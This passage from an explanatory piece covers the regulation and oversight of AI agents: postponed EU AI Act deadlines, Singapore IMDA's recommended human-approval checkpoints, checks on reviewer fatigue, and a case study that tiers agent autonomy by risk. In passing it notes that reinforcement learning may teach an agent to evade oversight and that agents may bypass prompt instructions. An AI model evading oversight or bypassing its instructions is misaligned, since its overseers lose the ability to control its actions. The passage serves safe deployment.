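No system has to comply yet. The rules for Annex III were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them along with the other high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply on December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which predates the postponement, identifies another difficulty for compliance: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. That is a good reason to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

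Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents and already available, though it is advice rather than law. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority updated in May and June, recommends requiring human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending messages
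- unusual behavior, such as opening a database outside the agent's task
- limits that users set themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

Converting the refund table would qualify under the first two. If the people who approve actions can't be reached, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, which is the opposite of a timer that lets the model decide. It prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may bypass or "forget" the instructions. For OpenClaw, it also advises testing that human approval works before deployment, for instance by attempting forbidden actions.

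IMDA wants organizations to check the human reviewers too, by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections may mean people approve everything without reading, and very fast answers may mean fatigue. These are only warning signs, as is the 93 percent approval rate in Claude Code.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a stricter policy. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests alone, with a sample audited every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to live systems.

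IMDA also advises against leaving an OpenClaw agent unsupervised for extended periods, and against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle financial transactions. A nine-hour run on the live shop would go against both. The owner could reduce the risk by having the agent work overnight on a copy of the shop, with no access to live payments or customer email, and moving the changes to the real shop after reviewing them at 07:00.
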